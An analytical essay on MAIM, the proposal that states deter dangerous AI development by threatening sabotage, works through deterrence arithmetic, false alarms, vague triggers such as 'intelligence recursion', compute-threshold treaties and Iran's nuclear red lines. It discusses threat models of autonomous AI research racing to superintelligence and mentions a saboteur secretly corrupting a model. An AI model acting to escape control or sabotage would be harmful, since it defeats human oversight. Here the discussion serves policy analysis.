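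Counting only explicit warnings can greatly understate how often deterrence works. Suppose a hundred governments would like to seize a neighbour's territory, but ninety never try because they know the neighbour's ally would respond. The ally explicitly warns only the ten that start preparing, and five of them back down. This method would give a success rate of 50 per cent, although the ally deterred 95 of the hundred governments. It can also overstate success if the ally warns governments that never meant to attack and their inaction is counted as success. The success of compellence is easier to measure, because few states would have handed over what the threatener wanted without a threat.

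The figure of 41 per cent is at best a rough guide for AI. Both states were major powers in only 20 of the 242 pairings of threatener and target, and all the threats involved military force, whereas much of MAIM involves covert sabotage. Sechser's threateners also stated what they wanted, and a state that left its rival guessing about its demands might well do worse.

### The cost of giving way

Rehman and colleagues object to MAIM on different grounds. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state that stops gives up about as much as one that is sabotaged, since it loses its programme either way. Similarly, if a town council orders a man to demolish his half-built house or have it bulldozed, he has little reason to comply. He may as well keep building and hope that the council doesn't carry out its threat.

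Whether it makes sense to keep building depends on the odds. Let V be the value to a state of succeeding with its AI project, K the project's cost, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and D any further damage that the saboteur then inflicts. On average, racing is worth (1 − s)V − K − sD. If holding back is worth zero, racing is worse than holding back only if:

s > (V − K) / (V + D)

Suppose V is 100 and K is 10 (the numbers here and in the rest of the section are invented). If the saboteur does no damage beyond stopping the project, D is 0 and sabotage must have more than a 90 per cent chance of working to deter. If D is 50, the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

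The bar is higher for a project that is well under way. K then covers only what the state has yet to spend, because stopping does not recover what it has already spent. If it has already spent 8 of the 10, the bar at D = 0 rises from 90 to 98 per cent. A halt is therefore harder to obtain than a decision not to start, even from a government that does not care about its pride.

So far the example assumes that the rival holds back too. If the rival races on, a state that holds back falls behind. Call this loss L. The condition becomes s > (V − K + L) / (V + D). With L at 40 and D at 50, the threshold rises from 60 to about 87 per cent. With D at 0, it is 130 per cent, so even perfectly reliable sabotage would not deter the state.

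That may overstate the problem, since a state that loses its project to sabotage also falls behind. If it suffers the full loss of 40, the bar at D = 50 is about 68 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two, because a state that raced and was stopped may have learned more than one that never tried. All these figures assume that a state which holds back is safe from attack (q = 0 in the earlier condition).

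### Whether sabotage could work well enough

A nuclear strike would almost certainly devastate its target, whereas Wildeford and Delaney call attacks on AI projects theoretical. A state could rebuild a ruined data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can restore an earlier copy. He also says that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

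Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney mentions a subtler possibility, in which a saboteur secretly corrupts a model, or merely claims to have, and the model's owner no longer dares to use it for military work.

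These are good reasons to expect sabotage to hurt a great power's project, but weaker reasons to expect a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, which the example requires when the saboteur threatens nothing else. Delay alone changes the calculation much less. If a delay reduces the value of success from 100 to 80, racing is still worth 70 after costs. Abecassis has this weakness in mind when he doubts the threat's potency.

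A threatener can raise D by threatening wider damage, as Abecassis expects it to, but the target knows that wider damage invites retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Suppose sabotage would work four times in five if tried. If the target is sure the attack will come, s is 0.8, above the 0.6 needed at D = 50. If it thinks fear of retaliation leaves only a 60 per cent chance of an attack, s falls to 0.48 and the target races.

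The threatener could instead reduce L by holding back too. In the example with L at 40, a believable promise to do so lowers the bar to 60 per cent. To get the same result through punishment, the threatener would have to raise D from 50 to between 77 and 117, depending on whether a sabotaged state also suffers from falling behind. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown. Wildeford and Delaney warn that each side might have trouble verifying that the other had slowed down. Abecassis suggests also studying inducements, such as a promise to share the benefits of AI. If both sides hold back and the promise is worth 20 to the target, the bar at D = 50 drops to 47 per cent.

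### Steering a rival or wearing it down

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the race. They doubt that a state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences once it foresaw the response. But even if one did, they argue, threats tied to an intelligence recursion would still give it a reason to choose a less risky method.

The arithmetic supports them, because the state is now comparing autonomous research with slower research instead of with nothing. Suppose nobody threatens the slower route, and success by it is worth 70 at the same cost of 10, for a net value of 60. Autonomous research would be worth 90 if it were safe from attack, but a 40 per cent chance of sabotage reduces that to 50, so the state takes the slower route. The chance of sabotage needed to make the state give up autonomous research has fallen from 90 to 30 per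 cent, without any wider punishment. This is a good answer to Rehman and colleagues, whose objection concerns a state that must give up its whole programme.

The threat works only if the threatener leaves the slower project alone. If it sabotages that project too, with a 30 per cent chance of success, the slower route is worth only 39 and the state goes back to autonomous research. Leaving the project alone may take self-control, because Abecassis notes that a model trained to be excellent at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so the permitted project may bring its owner closer to the forbidden one.

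Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat would slow a determined rival even if nobody attacked it, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. This is closer to attrition. If the rival can avoid the expense by giving up autonomous research, the expense helps to deter it from using that method. If it has to protect its data centres whichever method it uses, the expense may buy time, which is part of what Hendrycks and Khoja want, but it gives the rival no reason to prefer the slower method. Better protection also lowers s, so sabotage is a weaker deterrent the next time.

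For a rival that is already racing, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating interventions to show rising discomfort with what it is doing. These are compellent, since the punishment continues until the rival changes course. Schelling thinks the ideal compellent action would stop automatically when the target complied, but covert sabotage does not stop automatically. A state whose training runs keep failing may not know who is responsible, which of its activities provoked the attack or whether the attack is over. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who the saboteur is. That is plausible for a project that has not begun, since a general fear of sabotage may be enough to deter a state from starting it. A state already under attack has to know what the saboteur wants before it can comply, and a saboteur that wants the state to change methods would have to say which research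 is acceptable.

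## Vague triggers and mistaken detection

A threatener that tries to say which research is acceptable can go wrong in several ways. Suppose a teacher sets an essay to be written at home and wants to prevent cheating. If she forbids "too much help", neither she nor a pupil whose mother corrected his spelling can tell whether he has broken the rule. If she forbids all help, the rule is clear, but she can't see whether pupils follow it at home. If she also refuses to say whether a cheat will get a telling-off or a zero, her pupils still know exactly what to avoid and are unsure only about the punishment. And if she announces that anyone she suspects will get a zero, a pupil who wrote every word himself can get one because his essay was good enough to make her suspicious.

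The teacher's rules illustrate four faults: a vague boundary, an act the threatener cannot observe, uncertainty about the response, and a trigger that depends on the threatener's belief. A vague boundary means pupils give up more to comply, because a careful pupil will refuse even a spelling check. Deterrence depends on cheats being more likely to be punished than honest pupils, and poor observation narrows that difference by letting some cheats off and punishing some honest pupils. Uncertainty about the punishment leaves honest pupils as safe as they were. If the teacher punishes on suspicion alone, honest pupils' safety depends on how suspicious the teacher is, which they can do little about.

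### The wording of MAIM's triggers

Hendrycks and colleagues direct their threat at "destabilizing AI projects", a phrase that MIRI notes their paper never defines precisely. MIRI takes it to mean projects that could upset the balance of power by creating powerful new capabilities. An appendix lists some "critical capabilities", including highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology, but somebody still has to decide when a cyberattack is highly sophisticated. The phrase is also slightly circular, because a project destabilises relations between states partly by frightening them, so a rival can treat its own alarm as evidence that the project is destabilising.

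The intelligence recursion is a much narrower trigger. The paper defines it as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Hendrycks has since described it, in a post that MIRI quotes, as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". This is an activity, so a government can decide not to engage in it. But if "fully" is read literally, a laboratory that employed one person to approve each day's experiments would never meet the definition, even if AI systems did everything else. No rival would accept that reading, and any looser one, such as "almost entirely autonomous", brings back the borderline cases. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the activity, since a data centre where AI systems design their successors may look much like one where they write software for customers.

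The paper also warns that a project can expect to be disabled "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The trigger is therefore a rival's belief. A president who retaliated for a nuclear attack would also be acting on a belief, but the accused country could dispute it with evidence because whether an attack happened is a question of fact. To dispute a belief that its AI project is too risky, a state would have to change both its rival's forecast and its rival's tolerance for danger.

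The word "any" adds to the problem. If five rivals each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reaching this belief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent. (These numbers, like those in this section's other worked examples, are invented.) The sentence may be meant as a forecast of how frightened states will behave, and it is plausible as one. But a state that reads it as the terms of a threat learns very little about how to stay safe.

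### Recursion and current practice

The definition of recursion depends on a contrast with AI-assisted research, and that contrast has become harder to draw since the paper appeared. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the company's research priorities.

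Neither company has crossed the line as the paper draws it, because people are still in charge. It is much less clear when a rival could say that one of them had. A crude calculation shows why. Suppose AI does its share of the research in no time at all, while people take as long as ever over the rest. Research then goes twice as fast when the AI share is 50 per cent, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. A rival that fears this speed has no reason to wait for 100 per cent, yet no lower figure stands out as the place to act. (AI does not work instantly, and the share of research that Claude leads is not a share of working time, so the formula gives no estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is going now.)

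Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, expects AI's help to researchers to grow smoothly. A state could then advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Delaney, who describes even recursive self-improvement as "quite fuzzy and continuous", suggests that the United States might gradually add computing power and enlarge its training runs so that China never saw a clear break.

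Since skill at programming carries over to AI research, a state might also acquire the capability without trying to. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task like finding software vulnerabilities. A finished model can also improve considerably when engineers train it further or give it better tools. A government that promised never to build a model that can automate AI research might therefore break its promise by accident.

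Recursion has a real advantage over the list of critical capabilities as a trigger, because a promise not to run autonomous research is easier to keep. But the rival has to react very late. Abecassis says this is the latest possible point to react, because only a short step separates acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive advantage. He cites people who find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They may be right, but the rival would spend some of that time finding out that the recursion had begun.

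The published percentages would not help a rival much. Rivals know them only because the companies chose to release them, and a company that expected sabotage once its figure reached 50 per cent could stop publishing it or change what it meant by "leads".

### How many alarms would be false

An observer with fairly good intelligence can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 80 per cent of the projects that have crossed the line and raises a false alarm over 20 per cent of those that have not. If ten projects in a hundred have crossed, it raises eight alarms over those ten and eighteen over the other ninety. So 18 of its 26 alarms, about 69 per cent, concern states that held back.

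If the threatener attacks on every alarm, the threat can still deter, because crossing raises a state's risk of attack from 20 to 80 per cent. But more than two-thirds of the attacks will hit states that complied. That proportion rises as deterrence improves, so a threatener should trust its alarms least when it has deterred almost everyone. If only two projects in a hundred have crossed, about 92 per cent of the alarms are false.

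If the threatener attacks only when two independent observers both raise the alarm, it catches 64 per cent of crossings and wrongly attacks 4 per cent of restrained projects. The gap between these rates is still 60 percentage points, so the threat deters as well as before, while wrongful attacks fall from eighteen to three or four. Truly independent observers are hard to find, however, since two agencies that study the same satellite photographs will tend to make the same mistakes.

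Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each quarterly review has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a restrained state has a 46 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in three years. To keep the three-year risk down to 5 per cent, the observer would need a rate of about 0.4 per cent per review. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the observer keeps misreading the same building, fewer restrained states come under suspicion, but those that do stay under suspicion.

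*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives reasons to expect frequent detection errors. Arnold imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips, concluding that China is surging ahead, and beginning sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Counting chips can also lead a state to underestimate a rival. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. Arnold therefore recommends that intelligence services track algorithms, model designs and data efficiency as well as hardware, though these are much harder to observe.

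There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China for now, because American laboratories have lax security while leading Chinese firms work closely with their government and are harder to infiltrate, although many of those firms release their models openly. Each government has reason to hide its progress or spread false reports about it. Spies looking for signs of danger can also steal designs, so the country being watched may treat monitoring as part of the race.

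Arnold's examples show how mistakes could happen, but not whether the false-alarm rate would be closer to 2 per cent or 20. His argument is also stronger against a general threat to destabilising projects than against the recursion trigger. A fleet of thousands of AI systems needs a lot of hardware, and Hendrycks, in the post that MIRI quotes, expects a recursion to be discernible.

### How sure a threatener would want to be

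False alarms do harm only if somebody acts on them. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, formally model the decision whether to act, with cyberattacks in mind. One defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. She may miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none.

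All of these mistakes have happened. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered intrusions into its networks that came from Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

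In the model, an attacker gains x by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. He attacks only if x is greater than

Σ (πₛ − π₀ₛ) × rₛ

The sum runs over all the signals the defender might see. For each signal s, πₛ is its probability if the adversary attacks, π₀ₛ is its probability if nobody attacks, and rₛ is the chance that the defender retaliates against him after seeing it. The total is how much attacking raises his risk of retaliation. It is the (p − q) of the earlier condition, worked out signal by signal, with the harm from being attacked set at 1. For the observer who detects 80 per cent of crossings, the only signal that matters is the alarm. If the defender retaliates after every alarm, the sum is (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.6. If she retaliates after half of them, it is 0.3.

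The defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty party and y − 1 by retaliating against an innocent one. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only when y is greater than the chance that the suspect is innocent. After an alarm that has a 69 per cent chance of being false, y must exceed 0.69. False alarms therefore weaken deterrence both by putting restrained states at risk and by making a careful defender hesitate to act on true alarms.

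Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but that some other improvements in intelligence, including the pursuit of too much certainty, can weaken it. Suppose, for example, that an alarm leaves the threatener 70 per cent sure that a state has crossed the line, and that it attacks whenever it is at least 60 per cent sure. The alarm goes off for 80 per cent of states that cross and 20 per cent of those that don't. The threatener then acquires a test that confirms half of the true alarms and none of the false ones. When the test finds nothing, the threatener is only 54 per cent sure, so it doesn't attack. The risk of attack falls from 80 to 40 per cent for a state that crosses and from 20 per cent to zero for one that doesn't. The threat no longer leads to attacks on restrained states, but it deters less, because crossing now raises the risk of attack by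 40 percentage points instead of 60.

They also find that the defender does better if she can commit to a policy in advance, and that the best policy may be to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks. A government that adopted MAIM might likewise do well to rule out sabotage on weak evidence, and to say so.

One can apply the model to MAIM by treating the states that might cross the trigger as the attackers and sabotage as the retaliation. The attacker's condition carries over unchanged, but the defender's is too reassuring. In the model, the defender never gains from hitting an innocent party, whereas a state may well gain from setting back a restrained rival's AI programme. The defender also decides after the attack has happened, so caution cannot make it worse. But a state responding to a suspected recursion is trying to prevent a danger that may draw closer with every week it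 spends checking.

Suppose such a state weighs the harm it would avert by stopping a real crossing against the harm it would bring on itself by attacking a restrained rival. With the alarm that is false 69 per cent of the time, attacking is worthwhile if the harm averted is more than two and a quarter times the harm incurred. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the harm from a real crossing as a threat to survival. A government that agreed, and counted that harm as a hundred times worse than the harm from a wrongful attack, would do better to strike even if it saw only a 2 per cent chance that its rival had crossed.

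The model's most original result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more too, because the defender suspects them less. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics used North Korean internet addresses, because North Korea was already a prime suspect. This effect matters little when a state is watching a data centre whose owner it knows, but it matters more once sabotage starts, because the victim has to guess which of several rivals was responsible. If one rival is a notorious saboteur, the others can more safely sabotage projects, including restrained ones.

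### The pressure to strike first

Arnold describes a superpower that collects signs of an imminent breakthrough in a rival's laboratory. It can wait for better information, or attack and risk retaliation, which may look like a smaller risk than permanent domination. The rival can guess that the superpower is thinking this way, which produces what Schelling described as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, similarly warn that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because neither side would know when the danger had arrived and each would be likely to misread the other.

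How seriously to take this warning depends on how AI advances. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, states will find no obvious threshold, but missing one step will do them little harm, so they can check before acting. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a recursion could carry one state far ahead of the rest, missing it could be fatal, and a frightened government will act on weak evidence. The hair trigger is therefore most dangerous if MAIM's supporters are right about how AI will advance. It could also arise if progress is gradual but governments believe a rival could suddenly pull far ahead. Mazarr accepts this, since he thinks perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he sees no sign so far that Washington or Beijing believes it.

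### The case for ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja reject the demand for exact red lines. They say MAIM already has a useful red line, since disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were autonomously engineering the next generation. More importantly, they hold that deterrence works by shaping how a rival perceives risk. Exact lines can do this, but so can deliberate ambiguity and continuing communication.

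Their main example is the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a "sufficiently destructive" cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The threshold is imprecise, but no rival seems interested in finding out where it lies, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. They also point out that the law constrains people effectively with undefined terms such as "reasonable". They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoids such terms, particularly fragile.

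They accept that a trigger can be too vague to give a rival useful guidance, as with a threat to sabotage any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But they think states can start with ambiguous lines and use detailed, continuing talks to clarify how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks fail, the rival will learn from early, limited attacks that it has crossed a line. Delaney gives a similar example from Europe. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

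In the European example, only the response is uncertain. The border is on the map, and a pilot who stays on his own side of it has nothing to fear. This kind of ambiguity does not harm a restrained state and may even strengthen the threat. If crossing will bring a loss of either 50 or 150, with equal odds, the average loss is 100, and a cautious government will probably fear the gamble more than a certain loss of 100. Ambiguity about which act is forbidden, however, can put a restrained state at risk. If a state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival already counts the state's current project as a crossing, continuing that project exposes it to 40 per cent of the risk of crossing openly.

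In the cyber example, "sufficiently destructive" is both a vague boundary and a hint about the response. But a government can stay well clear of that boundary while giving up almost nothing, by not attacking other countries' power stations. To stay equally clear of "destabilizing AI projects", it might have to give up advanced AI. Baliga and colleagues mention North Korea's hack of Sony Pictures and Russia's hack of the Democratic National Committee, so the ambiguous threat has at most stopped the worst cyberattacks. The threat may not be why those attacks haven't happened, either, because a state that isn't at war with the United States has little to gain from blacking out its cities.

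Vague terms work in law partly because courts can correct mistakes. A driver can't look up exactly what "reasonable care" requires, but if he is accused of failing to take it, he can give evidence to a judge who did not bring the charge. A higher court can overturn the judge's decision, and published judgments make the term clearer to other drivers. A state that sabotages a rival hears no defence and relies on secret evidence, and no higher court can overturn its decision. If it acts covertly, it also doesn't explain its reasons, so other states learn little about what would provoke sabotage.

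Ongoing talks are the nearest substitute for a court. A state could announce a large training run in advance, explain its purpose and hear its rival's objections while it could still change the plan. This would help, but governments have reasons to hold back. A government that says exactly what it will tolerate invites its rival to go right up to that limit, and revealing what it has seen may expose its spies.

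Limited attacks communicate poorly unless the victim knows it is under attack. Baliga and colleagues recount that while the Stuxnet worm was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm. An AI laboratory whose training runs keep failing might likewise blame its own engineers. The saboteur could avoid this confusion by attacking openly, but that is higher on the escalation ladder and more likely to provoke retaliation. Also, if a state learns where the line is by being attacked, it had no chance to avoid that first attack.

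### Inspections

Inspections would reduce the errors. Suppose one project in ten has crossed the line. If inspections raised the detection rate from 80 to 95 per cent and cut the false alarm rate from 20 to 2 per cent, the share of alarms that were false would fall from 69 to 16 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying the location of hardware and using AI to help inspect data centres, and they call the early research on such methods promising. Arnold had earlier criticised the original paper for relying on such AI tools, because they did not exist yet and might arrive only after AI had passed the thresholds that matter. Human inspectors could start sooner, but the recursion trigger would be hard for them to check, because they would have to establish who was directing the research as well as what the chips were doing.

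Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. A more basic objection, from Abecassis, is that this argument is circular. The threat depends on a red line that the threatener cannot monitor without inspections, but the threatener gets inspections only if the threat has already worked. Abecassis thinks a threatener could avoid this problem only by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. He considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

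The problem is not completely circular, because the threatener has some evidence from espionage, and the risk of its mistakes gives restrained states a reason to cooperate. Suppose a restrained state faces a 20 per cent risk of wrongful attack and would lose 100 if attacked. If admitting inspectors would cut that risk to 2 per cent, it would reduce the state's expected loss by 18. The state should admit them unless it values the secrets they might learn at more than 18. The threatener does not need to threaten any other assets.

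Accepting inspections to avoid a mistaken attack has drawbacks. The threatener's leverage comes from its own errors, so a threatener with worse intelligence can demand more. Inspections also protect the state only if the threatener believes the findings and then leaves the state alone. Some restrained states will refuse inspections because they have military secrets in the same buildings or fear that the inspectors will pick out targets for sabotage. If the threatener treats every refusal as proof that a state has crossed the line, it will attack these states too.

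A threatener could also tie the threat to a refusal of inspections, which everybody can observe. "Admit inspectors or we will sabotage your data centres" is a clear demand and involves no circularity. But it is compellence rather than deterrence, and the threatener would be attacking a state for refusing inspections, whatever its data centres were being used for.

### Earlier triggers

The alternative is to draw the line where outsiders can see it. Abecassis proposes drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, better transparency could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins of safety.

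*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a detailed treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations in total, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

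Governments would enforce these limits by tracing existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and by tracking new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The plan also includes challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to inspect a site it suspects. These inspections provide some of the means to correct mistaken suspicions that MAIM lacks, because a suspected state can let inspectors in to count its chips.

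Such a trigger is much less vague than "destabilizing AI projects", and a state can tell whether it is complying, but it requires far more restraint. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers had passed the proposed limit before anyone could adopt it. A state that threatened to enforce it today would therefore be demanding that developers stop. Developers would also lose much work unrelated to superintelligence, and Abecassis concedes that drawing the line earlier would delay some of AI's other benefits. States would find the limit easier to accept under a treaty that also bound their rivals, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for one does not yet exist.

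Counting operations leaves part of the detection problem unsolved. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some kinds of AI research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without larger training runs. Research can take place on a whiteboard or on a few permitted chips, so this part of the agreement would again depend on judgement and espionage. Better algorithms would also make a model trained just under the limit more dangerous each year. Members could change the thresholds after the treaty came into force, and they would probably have to keep lowering them to maintain the same protection.

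## Moving triggers: what restraint bought the targets of earlier threats

A limit that has to keep falling is a moving trigger, one that the threatener tightens or replaces after the target has adjusted to it. Suppose a man tells his neighbour that he will call the police if he hears her music after eleven. She switches it off before eleven every night. He still can't sleep, so he changes the hour to ten, and she switches it off before ten. She has kept both rules, but she has given way twice and doesn't know whether he will say nine next.

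States get into the same position because a target has good reason to stop just short of a line. Under the stated terms, stopping earlier would mean giving up more without becoming any safer. But the threatener chose the line as a rough guide to when it would be in danger, and a target just short of it is still frightening. If the threatener worries about what the target may do later, it will want to draw a new line further back.

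A target that expects the line to move has less reason to respect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target loses 30 by accepting each demand, and that refusing brings a 60 per cent chance of an attack in which it would lose 100. If there is only one demand, the target should comply, because it loses 30 instead of an expected 60. But if each concession has a chance r of leading to another identical demand, a target that always complies loses 30 ÷ (1 − r) on average. When r is above one half, this is more than 60, so the target does better to refuse at the start. Complying once and then refusing would not help, because the target would lose 30 and then, more often than not, face the expected loss of 60 anyway.

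Some new demands are reasonable. The man may have started a job with early shifts, in which case some hour would satisfy him and he could say which. If he wants his neighbour to move out, no hour would satisfy him. She can't tell his motive from his first two demands, since he might make the same ones in either case. She could ask what has changed since he said eleven, and whether he would put in writing that he won't ask for an hour earlier than ten.

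Lines can also move outwards, when a threatener lets a target cross one and then draws another. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that governments seriously damaged their own credibility by repeatedly shifting their red lines for Iran. Iran has experienced shifts in both directions, and the direction determines which kind of credibility suffers. Letting the target cross a line lowers p, the chance of attack it expects if it crosses, while tightening the line after the target has complied raises q, the chance it expects if it holds back.

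### Iran up to the 2015 agreement

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites three months before Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American action against Iran.

The dispute is mainly about enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so these percentages understate a country's progress towards a bomb. The Belfer Center's *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013) estimates that a country with uranium enriched to 20 per cent has done about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade.

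In 2012 the United States and Israel threatened Iran over different red lines. The Obama administration said it would not allow Iran to develop a nuclear weapon. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the administration never defined what would count as acquiring one, though enrichment to 90 per cent could be an indicator. Hymans and Gratias contrast this line with that of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who ruled out even the capability to make a weapon. They say his view treats a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb. Iran could therefore cross the Israeli line while still well short of the American one.

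Israel's own red line was unsettled. At the end of August 2012, the *New York Times*, in a story that Common Dreams (2012) criticises as alarmist, described it as Iran's capacity to make nuclear weapons somewhere Israel could not destroy. Four weeks later, Netanyahu drew a line across a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), he said that the world must stop Iran before it completed the second of three stages, when it would have enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. He expected Iran to complete that stage by the following summer at the latest.

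Netanyahu chose enrichment for a reason similar to Abecassis's for drawing the AI line at chips. Enrichment plants were large and visible, whereas engineers could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which spies might never find. Netanyahu was confident that Iran would back down when faced with a clear line.

He did not say how many kilograms he meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentions unconfirmed reports of 240, but adds that about 200 might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. The Jerusalem Center's *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) gives 225, and the Belfer Center gives 250.

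Iran stayed below all of these. Figures in the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* imply that by February 2013 it had made 280 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent but held 167 as gas, the form that centrifuges can enrich further. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.) By November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran had made 410 kilograms and held 196 as gas. It had turned most of the rest into oxide to make fuel for a medical research reactor in Tehran. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert quoted by Ynetnews, thought Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

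He may have been right, but the speech did not start this policy. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's 20% Enriched Uranium Stockpile* records that the stock of gas had already fallen from 101 to 91.4 kilograms between May and August 2012. Israel had made threats before the speech, so they could still have been a cause, but Iran also needed fuel for its reactor. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

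Israel did not bomb Iran in those years, but Netanyahu's office said, while Iran was still below the line, that the country was "closer than ever" to enriching enough for a bomb. In November 2013 Iran signed an interim agreement with the United States and five other powers that required it to eliminate its whole stock of 20 per cent gas within six months. Netanyahu called it a "historic mistake". The Belfer Center's article argues that by his own measure he should have welcomed it. His position was partly consistent, because he had said in 2012 that the line would give more time to persuade Iran to dismantle its weapons programme altogether. But an Iranian official who had believed that staying below the line would keep Iran safe would have concluded that more demands would follow.

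Iran's critics read the same record as evasion. The Jerusalem Center counted everything Iran had produced, which by early 2013 was well above the Israeli line, and warned that stopping one part of the programme would let the others advance. Netanyahu pointed out that Iran had doubled the centrifuges at its underground plant near Qom within a year. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* calculates that by July 2014 the oxide would have been enough for a weapon if Iran had turned it back into gas and enriched it further. The institute thought the conversion back would take only months. (The Arms Control Association had described this as difficult, but it was writing about finished fuel plates.)

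The critics had a point, because Iran obeyed the line while adding centrifuges. The extra centrifuges let it turn the same stock into bomb material sooner, so the 200-kilogram limit gave Israel less warning each year. This would have been a fair reason to revise the line, even though Iran had not crossed it.

### From the agreement to the strikes

In July 2015 Iran and the six powers agreed on longer-term limits. For fifteen years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also had to admit inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

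Covert attacks on Iran also seem to have eased. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists, allegedly by Israel, in 2010, 2012 and 2020, and attacks on Iranian sites from 2021 onwards. It lists no attacks between 2012 and 2020, but it names only the better-known ones, so the gap is weak evidence at best.

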